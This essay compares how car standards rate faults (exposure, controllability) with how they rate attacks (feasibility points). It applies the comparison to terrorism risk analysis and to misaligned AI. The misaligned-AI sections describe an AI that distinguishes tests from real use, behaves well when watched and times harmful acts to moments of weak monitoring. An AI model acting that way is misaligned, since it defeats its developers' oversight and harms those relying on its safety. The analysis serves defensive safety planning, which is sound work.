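# Rating attack feasibility instead of exposure and controllability, in cars and for misaligned AI

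## How the car industry rates accidents and attacks

Carmakers rate the dangers of the electronics that brake, steer and accelerate a car under two international standards. ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers accidents caused by a malfunction, and ISO/SAE 21434, which dates from August 2021, covers deliberate attacks. One hazard can fall under both. Suppose a car's brakes stop working at 90 km/h in heavy traffic. The cause may be a fault, such as a failed circuit in the brake control module, or an attacker who has got into the car's internal network and is sending the brake unit forged commands to release hydraulic pressure. The injuries would probably be the same, but engineers rate the two causes differently. For the fault, they ask how often the car is in a situation where failing brakes would be dangerous and how readily people could still avoid the crash. For the attack, they ask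 how much effort it would take.

The car industry rates accidents and attacks differently, and the difference also matters for AI. An AI system that works against its developers' intentions is a product that behaves wrongly, as in an accident, and it may also act as an intruder would, as in an attack.

### Rating a fault

ISO 26262 is a standard for functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Schildbach points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) that the standard's scope is narrow. Harm means physical injury to people, so damage to the car does not count, and a malfunction is any failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. The current edition dates from December 2018. Its volume on hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*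 (2018), now has the status "to be revised".

Engineers do the rating early in design, in a step called hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways a system could malfunction, place each malfunction in a range of driving situations, and rate every combination that could hurt someone. They ignore the system's own safety mechanisms, so that the rating describes the danger those mechanisms must protect against. For example, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, builds 201 driving situations from six variables (speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians) and identifies nine hazards for the vehicle as a whole.

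Each combination of malfunction and situation receives a class for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The percentages below come from non-binding guidance in an annex to the standard.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability; no time share given | Simply controllable: 99% or more of drivers or other road users avoid harm |
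| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability: under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability: 1% to 10% of operating time | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability: over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

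All three scales also have a class 0, which covers events that injure nobody for severity, barely conceivable situations for exposure, and malfunctions that people can generally control for controllability. Raters can base severity on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 0 to 6. An event then belongs in S3 if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury is above 10 percent.

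Exposure concerns only the driving situation. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the standard's wording, which describes a situation that can be hazardous if "coincident with the failure mode under analysis". Engineers therefore assign an exposure class to driving on a wet road but not to a broken circuit. For brief events such as an emergency manoeuvre, the annex counts occurrences instead of time, from less than once a year for most drivers (E1) to almost every journey (E4). Engineers can take many values from a catalogue of situations that the German Association of the Automotive Industry compiled from driving statistics. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on this kind of hazard analysis, includes a baseline with simpler rules. It gives urban roads and highways E4 and parking E3, then lowers the class by one for bad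 weather or poor visibility.

Sources disagree on the share of time each exposure class covers. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* assigns "under 1 percent" to E1 and 1 to 10 percent to E2, one class lower than in the table above. It also infers that each class is ten times as probable as the one below. These two claims are inconsistent, because E3 would then cover 10 to 100 percent and leave nothing for E4. Becker and colleagues associate E4 with more than 10 percent of driving time, which fits the table.

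Controllability rates how well the people involved could avoid harm. According to Schildbach's summary, it is judged for an average driver in suitable condition with standard training, and it also takes into account pedestrians or other drivers who can get out of the way. C3 includes any event in which more than one in ten people would be harmed, even if most would not be. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue that the classes cannot apply directly to highly automated vehicles because they assume an attentive driver.

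The same annex sets out the reasoning behind the classes as a formula. Risk R is a function of how often the hazardous event occurs (f), of controllability and of severity, and the frequency is itself a product:

R = F(f, C, S), with f = E × λ

Here λ is the rate at which the system fails. In the hazard analysis, engineers rate E, C and S to determine how small λ must be, rather than estimating λ itself. For random hardware failures, Schildbach gives a target of 10 FIT at the strictest level, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. If the dangerous situation takes up 10 percent of operating time, then f = 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure during that situation per billion hours of driving. The multiplication is valid only if faults occur independently of the situation, which is not true when an attacker chooses the moment.

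Even without an attacker, software fits the formula less well, because its errors come from mistaken requirements and coding bugs rather than from wear or random failure. These errors recur whenever the same conditions do. Testing cannot cover all of those conditions, so for software ISO 26262 relies mainly on a disciplined development process, and the hazard's grade determines how strict that process must be.

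The grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Hazards below A fall under QM, for quality management, and need no safety measures beyond ordinary good engineering. The function F never appears in algebraic form. A table does its work:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
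| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

A shortcut for finding the rating is to add the three class numbers, provided none of them is 0. A sum of 6 or less gives QM, 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. This works because each step in exposure represents roughly a factor of ten in probability, and each step in controllability represents roughly a factor of ten in the share of people who fail to avoid the harm. Adding the class numbers therefore roughly multiplies the probabilities. Of the 36 combinations, 18 give QM and only one gives D.

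Becker and colleagues rated the loss of braking for a driver who brakes hard at 40 to 100 km/h, in heavy traffic with few pedestrians, on a good road with moderate bends. A collision could kill (S3), such situations are common (E4) and the driver can do little (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. Schrade, in a dissertation on purely electromechanical brakes, likewise concluded that such a system must guarantee low decelerations with ASIL D. The examples in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) rate inadvertent airbag deployment D, failed brake lights B and the loss of the rear lights on both sides A.

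Another combination that Becker and colleagues rated shows how much exposure affects the grade. The car swerves unintentionally while the driver is making an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at more than 100 km/h. Severity and controllability are again at their highest, S3 and C3, but such manoeuvres are uncommon, so exposure drops to E2 and the grade to B. A hazard that can kill may even be graded QM if the situation is rare enough and drivers can usually cope. Becker and colleagues warn that such a grade does not make the injury less severe. Engineers grade each hazard by its worst situation and then write a safety goal with the same ASIL, in this case to prevent insufficient or lost braking under all operating conditions. More detailed requirements inherit the grade. The study produced eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements for the whole braking system, including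 requirements for detecting faults and switching to a safe state.

### Rating an attack

None of this deals with the forged brake command. Schildbach lists the absence of security among the criticisms of ISO 26262, though he regards security as a largely separate matter that engineers can tackle on its own. ISO/SAE 21434 covers security for road vehicles and replaced SAE J3061, a guideline from 2016. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run a certified cybersecurity management system. This requirement took effect in the EU in July 2022 for new vehicle types and in July 2024 for first registrations, according to Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*. ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but guidance from the UN body behind the regulation treats compliance with it as a good way to meet at least part of the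 requirement.

The procedure for rating attacks is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Xie and Wang (2026), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, match its steps to clauses 15.3 to 15.9 of the standard, and Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, illustrate several of them with brakes. Their example is unintended full braking, but the same steps serve for lost braking:

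1. Asset identification (15.3). Engineers list what an attacker could compromise and what damage would follow. The asset here is the traffic of messages to the brakes, the property to protect is its integrity, and the damage scenario is a collision at speed.
2. Threat scenario identification (15.4). They name what could bring the damage about, here forged messages on the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units.
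3. Impact rating (15.5). They rate how bad the damage would be for road users.
4. Attack path analysis (15.6). They trace the ordered steps from an entry point to the harm. Xie and Wang give two routes to a controller's software, one through the diagnostic port and one through the USB socket of the infotainment unit, from which the attacker moves deeper into the car.
5. Attack feasibility rating (15.7). They rate how easily someone could carry out each path, as high, medium, low or very low.
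6. Risk value determination (15.8). They combine impact and feasibility into a number from 1, the lowest risk, to 5. Where several paths lead to the same harm, the easiest one counts.
7. Risk treatment decision (15.9). They decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, pass it on (through insurance, for instance) or accept it.

The engineer rates an attack's impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. An attack that copies a driver's location history could rate as severe for privacy and negligible for safety, whereas losing the brakes would matter mainly for safety and operation. The attack standard covers more kinds of harm than ISO 26262, which would rate an attack that physically endangers nobody no higher than S0.

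ISO/SAE 21434 takes its scale for safety impact from ISO 26262. S0 becomes negligible, S1 moderate, S2 major and S3 severe. Brake failure in fast traffic is therefore rated S3, or severe, whether a faulty circuit or an attacker caused it. Costantino and colleagues counted fifteen citations of ISO 26262 in the text of ISO/SAE 21434 and found that no other standard was as closely tied to ISO/SAE 21434.

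The two procedures treat likelihood differently. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* rates risk by combining attack feasibility and impact, so feasibility replaces the exposure used in rating faults. Feasibility also replaces the failure rate, since engineers can't measure on a test bench how often a car will be attacked. Controllability has no separate class. The most detailed method the standard suggests for rating feasibility adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs.

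The standard defines attack feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack path successfully. Some authors describe it as a probability (Xie and Wang, for example, write of the probability that a threat will occur), but an easy attack that nobody wants to make will rarely happen. Anyone with enough driving data can measure exposure, which is a share of time, whereas feasibility is an estimate of effort. A fault that causes a loss of braking has a high grade because cars spend much of their time in traffic where brakes matter, while an attack with the same effect has a high risk value only if some route to the brakes takes little enough effort.

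### Misaligned AI as fault or adversary

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes the defences and chooses time, place and method accordingly, such as an intruder who finds the diagnostic port locked and tries the infotainment unit instead. A corroded connector is not an adaptive adversary, because it fails in the same way whatever the carmaker has done to protect the brakes. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This excludes plain errors, such as a camera system misreading a speed limit sign in fog, because the system is not pursuing anything.

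Read literally, the car standards allow misalignment to be treated as a fault. ISO 26262 counts any behaviour that departs from the design intent as malfunctioning, and a misaligned AI departs from it by definition. Work such as *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* already discusses AI within the tradition of safety levels, and is mainly concerned with testing on inputs unlike the training data. On this view, engineers can look for an AI system's failure conditions much as they look for bugs. The attack standard also supports this view, since it defines an attacker as a person, group or organization, and an AI system is none of these.

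Researchers in the field called AI control take the opposite view and plan for an adversary. They design safeguards that should hold even if the AI system tries to defeat them. A fault does not depend on whether anyone is watching, but a capable system with its own goals may be able to tell a test from real use, behave well during the test, and cause harm where there is little monitoring. A clean test record would then be weak evidence of safety, and harmful acts would cluster in the situations that the safeguards cover least. If the developers closed one route, the system could look for another.

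This is a planning assumption and does not establish that any particular AI system has such ends. The comparison with a car hacker is also inexact. The developers of an AI system built the possible adversary themselves, so they can retrain it, restrict its access and run it thousands of times to see how often it attempts something harmful. A carmaker can do none of this with a criminal. Engineers also devised the feasibility scores with human attackers in mind, who need weeks to learn a system and money to buy tools. The question is whether ratings of attack feasibility suit the hazards of a capable misaligned AI better than ratings of exposure and controllability do.

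## Why exposure misleads when an attacker chooses the moment

Low exposure lowers a hazard's grade because a random fault is unlikely to occur during a rare situation. But an attacker who can tell when that situation has arrived can strike then.

### Average harm and the worst moment

Suppose a car spends a share wᵢ of its driving time in situation i, and losing the brakes in that situation does harm hᵢ. If the brakes fail at random λ times per hour, the expected harm per hour is

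λ × Σ wᵢhᵢ

The sum is an average of the harms, weighted by how common each situation is. An attacker who wants to do harm and is able to wait gets something else from a single attack:

maxᵢ (hᵢ − cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the attacker's loss from waiting for situation i, in the same units as the harm, and the attacker picks the situation where the harm minus cᵢ is largest. The shares wᵢ no longer appear in the formula and matter only to the extent that a rarer situation takes longer to arrive.

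Suppose a car is stationary or crawling 70 percent of the time (a failure then does harm of 0), in ordinary traffic 29.9 percent of the time (harm of 1), and descending a steep mountain road the remaining 0.1 percent (harm of 50). The average harm of a random failure is 0.299 + 0.05, or about 0.35. An attacker who waits for the mountain road does harm of 50, roughly 140 times as much. If the car is in ordinary traffic, the attacker will wait unless the drawbacks of waiting outweigh the 49 units of extra harm. This assumes that the attacker wants to do harm. A thief would choose the moment of greatest gain, which is probably when the car is empty.

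The change from average to maximum also changes how a defender should spend money. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared protecting sites against chance events with protecting them against a strategist, assuming that each unit of money buys a fixed reduction in damage. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the highest impact, while the best policy against a strategist is to spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

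### One hazard graded again

The same change affects the grades in ISO 26262. Suppose a fault stops a car's engine and prevents a restart, which can kill people only if the car is on a level crossing with a train approaching. A collision would be fatal (S3), the situation is very rare (E1), and between 90 and 99 percent of people would get out in time (C2). The class numbers add up to 6, which gives QM.

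If an attacker can read the car's position and waits until it is on the crossing, the probability that the malfunction coincides with the dangerous situation is close to 1, well above the 10 percent at which E4 begins. Exposure is therefore effectively E4 instead of E1, which raises the sum to 9 and the grade from the bottom of the scale to ASIL C. If the attacker also jams the door locks, so that fewer than 90 percent of people escape, C2 becomes C3, the sum rises to 10 and the grade to ASIL D, the top of the scale.

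Treating every exposure class as E4 would move 14 of the 18 QM combinations in the ISO 26262 table out of QM, and four combinations would be graded D instead of one. Treating every controllability class as C3 as well would make the grade depend on severity alone, with B for S1, C for S2 and D for S3. A carmaker could no longer tell from the grades which of two deadly attacks to deal with first. It would need another measure to rank them, and one candidate is the effort each attack takes.

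Carmakers should not adopt these recalculated grades as they stand, because a deliberate act has no failure rate for an ASIL to limit. The recalculation only shows how much a low grade can depend on the situation being rare. Engineers who adapted the accident scheme to attacks dropped exposure early on. Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009) rated threats to safety by severity, controllability and an attack probability that they derived from the effort an attack requires. Their report, *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, was written for an EU-funded project whose partners included BMW and Bosch.

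### What waiting costs

An attacker still has to wait for a rare situation, and the effort of waiting depends on the attack. Someone following the car with a laptop has to work the whole time, while software already planted in the car can check its position every second with no further effort from the attacker. ISO/SAE 21434 partly accounts for this in the window of opportunity, the factor that rates how much access to the target an attack needs and how hard that access is to get. A long wait may add to the rated effort, but it does not divide the risk by about a thousand, as the three steps from E4 down to E1 do for a random fault.

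For an attacker with planted software, the main cost of waiting is the chance that someone finds and closes the hole first. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for states that stockpile undisclosed software flaws. The stakes s vary from one period to the next, and the attacker strikes only when they reach a threshold T. The value V of holding a flaw, in the equation that SiliconANGLE (2014) printed, is

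V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + δSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × δPV

G(T) is the average gain from a strike, and δ (w in the original) discounts later gains. Stealth, S, is the probability that the flaw is still usable after the attacker uses it. Persistence, P, is the probability that it is still usable if the attacker does not use it.

The equation simplifies for an attacker who needs one strike on one car. Set S to 0, δ to 1 and the gain to 1, and let q be the chance that the rare situation arises on a given day. Then

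V = q / (1 − (1 − q)P)

and V is the probability that the attacker gets the right moment before the hole closes. If the situation arises once in two years, q is 1/730. Axelrod and Iliev, as Threatpost reports, took 312 days, the average duration of an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maker, as a benchmark for stealth. If a hole in a car lasted that long on average, P would be 311/312 and the attacker would succeed in about 30 percent of cases. An attacker with access to 100 such cars, who does not mind which one to hit, would see a suitable moment about once a week and succeed in about 98 percent.

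The rarity of a situation matters again if the carmaker closes security holes quickly. If holes lasted ten days on average, the attacker with one car would get the right moment in only 1.4 percent of cases, though the attacker with 100 cars would still get it in about 61 percent. Protection depends on how fast the carmaker closes holes and how many cars share them, and driving statistics include neither.

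According to The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, Axelrod and Iliev's model favours holding a flaw back longer the more persistent it is, and using it sooner the stealthier it is. Attackers also have more reason to wait when the stakes vary than when they are constant. The stakes in driving vary greatly, since the same loss of braking is harmless in a car park and deadly on a mountain road. Some of the model's inputs are hard to measure, which is partly why Paulson and Griffin built a rival model with fewer such inputs in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. The percentages above illustrate how the parts interact and are not estimates for any real car.

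### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism in the United States had argued about this problem well before the car industry had an attack standard. After the attacks of September 2001 the government created the Department of Homeland Security, and national laboratories offered it probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for accidents in nuclear reactors. A common version multiplies three numbers:

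Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) questioned whether such formulas can guide spending. One of his objections was that they leave out any correlation between their terms. Suppose a site is unguarded one day in ten, and an attack succeeds only on an unguarded day. If terrorists attack on one day in ten, multiplying the two averages gives a 1 percent chance of a successful attack per day. But if they attack on exactly the unguarded days, the chance is 10 percent. An engineer makes the same error by multiplying exposure by a rate of attack as if the two were independent.

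In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and followed each possible attack through a tree of successive events, using experts' probabilities for the terrorists' choices. The reviewers objected that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". They argued that the experts' figures were conditional on past events, while terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to any visible weakness. They also found plain mathematical mistakes and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the deficiencies. They considered probability theory suited to the task but wanted models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees.

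Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the older method in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They argued that expected loss is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that all probabilities, whether of an earthquake or a terrorist's decision, are conditional on what the analyst currently knows. Experts could, for example, rank possible attacks by technical difficulty. The position has some force, because anyone dividing a budget between two threats is acting on some belief about how likely each one is, and stating that belief as a number at least lets others check it.

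*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a series of small examples. In the first, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may fail, and carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore have a probability of zero. In the second example, the attacker carries out whichever attack the experts rank first, so a list in random order would have been just as accurate.

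In a third example, an attacker strikes only on a day when the chance of success is at least p. Suppose each day's chance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An attacker who strikes at once succeeds half the time. One who sets p = 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 percent of the time. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, so an engineer cannot determine it from the target alone.

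The example that is hardest to answer holds even if the attacker has not seen the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox invent records of past attacks in which type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B 11 percent. A defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the B attacks. The elite succeeded in 50 percent of their A attacks and 91 percent of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers in 5 and 10 percent, so B was easier for both groups. Stronger defences against A would push attackers towards B and roughly double each group's success rate.

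Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their examples do refute the general claim that assessing an opponent is fundamentally the same as assessing a machine, but they do not show how often the older method goes wrong in practice, because all their data are hypothetical. Brown and Cox also cited Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, whose forecasts they described as slightly less useful than random guesses.

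Part of this criticism also applies to attack feasibility. The experts in the first example rank attacks by technical difficulty, which is close to what a TARA does. ISO/SAE 21434 avoids the worst of the problem by defining feasibility as how easy an attack is, regardless of whether anyone will attempt it. But if a carmaker blocks the easy attack paths and accepts the risk on those with very low feasibility ratings, an attacker who learns the ratings will know which paths are less defended.

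### Modelling the attacker's choice

Modelling how the attacker decides is a middle course between supplying the attacker's probabilities by hand and giving them up altogether. Cox and others favoured two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the best result. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes their view that such models are a practical approach to antiterrorism risk analysis.

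Brown and Cox give an example with two targets. An attacker can carry out either plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance, but not both. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. The attacker wants only to succeed and may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The table gives the expected deaths in thousands. Brown and Cox discuss the first two rows, and the figures in all three can be calculated from their numbers.

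| What the attacker can find out first | Defend A heavily | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 600 | 60 | 120 |
| Whether B will work | 612 | 180 | 144 |
| Whether A and B will work (choosing A if both will) | 450 | 342 | 144 |

An analyst who knows only that plan A has a 30 percent chance of working and plan B a 60 percent chance will predict an attack on B and defend B. That is the right choice if the attacker knows no more than the analyst. But if the attacker can test plan B in advance, there is a 40 percent chance that they will find it fails and switch to A, which is undefended. Light protection of both targets then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection of B.

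Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means protecting both lightly. By their own numbers, an attack has a 72 percent chance of success when the attacker can investigate both plans, and a 60 percent chance when the attacker can find out nothing. These figures do not support their suggestion that the defender is safest when the attacker can investigate both plans because a well-informed attacker sometimes calls the attack off.

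Adversarial risk analysis also attaches probabilities to the attacker's circumstances. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the method from one side's point of view, usually the defender's. The defender writes down probability distributions for what the attacker might want, believe and be capable of. A computer repeatedly draws a possible attacker from these distributions and works out that attacker's best attack. The defender takes the share of draws in which an attack is best as the probability of that attack, the output the National Research Council asked for, and then picks the defence with the highest expected value.

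In the two-target game, suppose the defender is unsure whether the attacker can test plan B. Protecting B heavily is better if there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that the attacker cannot test it. Otherwise, protecting both lightly is better. The defender still has to judge a probability, but it now concerns the attacker's access to information, which intelligence may help the defender estimate.

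In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua estimate the chance of a hijacking attempt to decide whether an aircraft should carry undercover marshals. In their example, marshals cut a hijacking's chance of success from 80 to 10 percent, at some cost. With the values they assign to each outcome, marshals are worth having if the chance of an attempt exceeds about 31 percent. They calculate that chance instead of asking experts for it. They describe two classes of attacker, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and base the calculation on a range of possible aims and beliefs for each.

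Classical game theory also models the attacker, but under stricter assumptions. It usually assumes that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, and know that they know them, which is unrealistic when opponents conceal information. Banks and colleagues add that game theory tends towards pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible. Adversarial risk analysis has weaknesses too. To predict the attacker, the defender may have to model how the attacker predicts the defender, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop where the information runs out, use a distribution that expresses ignorance from there, and check whether the results are sensitive to it. The distributions also leave out any attack option the defenders haven't thought of.

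One such model can cover both accidents and attacks. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) treats an unintentional physical threat as a chance event and the cyber threat as a decision by an attacker who has seen the defences. A model of a car's brakes could likewise treat a broken circuit as a chance event and a forged command as an attacker's decision, and exposure would apply only to the circuit. Zhuang and Bier (2007) proposed a similar model for a country that must divide a limited budget between protection from terrorism and protection from natural disasters.

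### Luck, deadlines and ignorance

Defenders of frequencies can reply that real attackers cannot always choose the worst moment, because they have deadlines, misjudge what the car is doing, and have tools that fail. Defenders can add that a rule of always preparing for the worst harm would lead to absurd results, such as spending an entire security budget on smallpox when the terrorists cannot get the virus. The formula for the maximum already covers the smallpox case, because the cost of an attack the attacker cannot carry out is in effect infinite. The objections about deadlines, misjudgment and tool failure need testing with numbers.

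Let k be the share of attackers who can recognise the dangerous situation and wait for it, while the rest strike at a random moment. If the situation takes up a share w of driving time, the probability that an attack falls in it is

k + (1 − k)w

If a situation takes up 0.1 percent of driving time, a random fault has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring during it. If one attacker in a hundred can choose the moment, an attack has a 1.1 percent chance of occurring during that situation, which corresponds to E3. If one in ten can, the chance is just over 10 percent, which corresponds to E4. Exposure therefore misleads even if most attackers are too ignorant or hurried to choose the moment, and is roughly right only if almost none can.

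A deadline limits an attacker most when the target is one particular car. If the dangerous situation arises once in two years and the attacker has 30 days, the chance that it arises in time is about 4 percent. With 100 cars to choose from, the chance that it arises for at least one of them is about 98 percent. Frequency also matters when an attack disables a whole fleet at the same instant. Out of a million cars being driven, about 1,000 would be in a situation that takes up 0.1 percent of driving time. An attacker who instead programmed each car to fail on entering that situation could eventually hit far more of them, unless the first crashes revealed the attack.

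Human attackers are also less calculating than those in the models. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which, outside highly structured games such as chess, people rarely reason more than two steps into what an opponent expects. This limit matters when an attacker has to outguess the defender's analysis, as in the example of the five ranked attacks, but an attacker needs no such reasoning to wait for a car to reach a level crossing.

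For a misaligned AI, k can likewise be the share of harmful attempts that it could time to a moment of weak monitoring. Developers who considered only how rare such moments are would be assuming that k is close to zero. They could try to make this true, for instance by checking a random sample of the AI's actions so that it cannot tell which ones will be checked.

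## How attack feasibility is scored

An attacker who can choose the moment still has to carry out the attack. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how hard that is, using a method they choose. Annex G gives three example methods. The most detailed one uses a point system from laboratories that test smart cards and other secure IT products.

### From smart cards to cars

The Common Criteria are an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Laboratories in the scheme follow a manual that is also published as ISO/IEC 18045. The 2022 edition, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but its points table for the effort an attack takes gives no points for motivation. A fourth edition of the ISO text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026.

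Evaluators test a finished product by looking for attacks that work, scoring each one, and comparing the score with the resistance the maker claims. A product sold as resistant to attackers of High potential fails if an attack that scores 21 points succeeds against it. If the only successful attacks score 25 points or more, the product passes and the evaluators report the weakness. Evaluators estimate many scores, but they can also carry out a whole attack and record what it required.

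The method reached cars through EVITA, the EU-funded project behind the 2009 report by Ruddle and colleagues. EVITA studied cars that would warn each other of danger by radio. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, by Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues, summarises the project's procedure, which kept the Common Criteria's five factors and most of its points. The project's engineers estimated how hard each attack would be on the car networks of the time, before anyone had added security measures. A carmaker following ISO/SAE 21434 often has even less information, because the car may exist only as a design.

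### The five factors

The definitions below follow the Common Criteria manual.

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find a weakness, develop a method and carry out the attack, so months of work at a bench count as well as the minutes spent at the car.

Specialist expertise means general knowledge of the technology. A layman has no particular expertise, a proficient person is familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product, and an expert also knows the underlying protocols, algorithms and attack techniques. The top level, multiple experts, applies when different steps of the attack need experts from separate fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people still count as proficient.

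Knowledge of the item means knowledge of the particular product. It may be public, or the developer may share it with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement (restricted). At the second-highest level, only certain teams inside the company have it, and at the highest level, only a few individuals do.

Window of opportunity measures how much access to the target an attack needs. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult beyond that. The number of copies matters because some attempts destroy the device. An attack with a long elapsed time may need only brief access to the target, for instance if an attacker spends months on a spare control unit and then needs the victim's car for ten minutes. If the attacker cannot get enough access, the attack is impossible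 and receives no score.

Standard equipment, such as software from the internet, is easy for anyone to get. Specialised equipment, such as tools for measuring a chip's power consumption, takes some effort to acquire. Bespoke equipment is made to order, restricted in distribution or very expensive.

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, print the example points from Annex G:

| Factor | Level and points | | | | |
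|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0 | Up to 1 week: 1 | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 6 months: 17 | Over 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Multiple experts: 8 | |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 | Strictly confidential: 11 | |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 | |
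| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 7 | Multiple bespoke: 9 | |

The engineer picks one level for each factor and adds up their points. More points mean a harder attack and so a lower feasibility. All three schemes put their boundaries at the same totals, but ISO/SAE 21434 merges the two easiest classes.

| Total points | Common Criteria: attack potential needed | EVITA: attack probability | ISO/SAE 21434: attack feasibility |
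|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | 5 | High |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | 4 | High |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 3 | Medium |
| 20 to 24 | High | 2 | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 | Very low |

The maximum total is 57. No single factor reaches 20, the minimum for a low rating, so an attack must score points on at least two factors for its feasibility to be rated low or very low. An attack that takes a layman a year with public information, unlimited access and standard tools scores 19 and is rated medium.

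The factors can partly substitute for one another. An expert or a better tool may save time, so the same attack can have several scores. The Common Criteria manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for the technology.

In one of the manual's examples, locking a terminal after wrong guesses adds only one point. The terminal accepts numbers of four to six different digits and blocks simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. It locks after six wrong attempts, which limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Finding the number takes 42 hours on average, so the elapsed time scores 1 point. If the terminal never locked and the attacker made one guess per second, the search would take 42 minutes on average and score 0 points.

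### Disagreement over elapsed time

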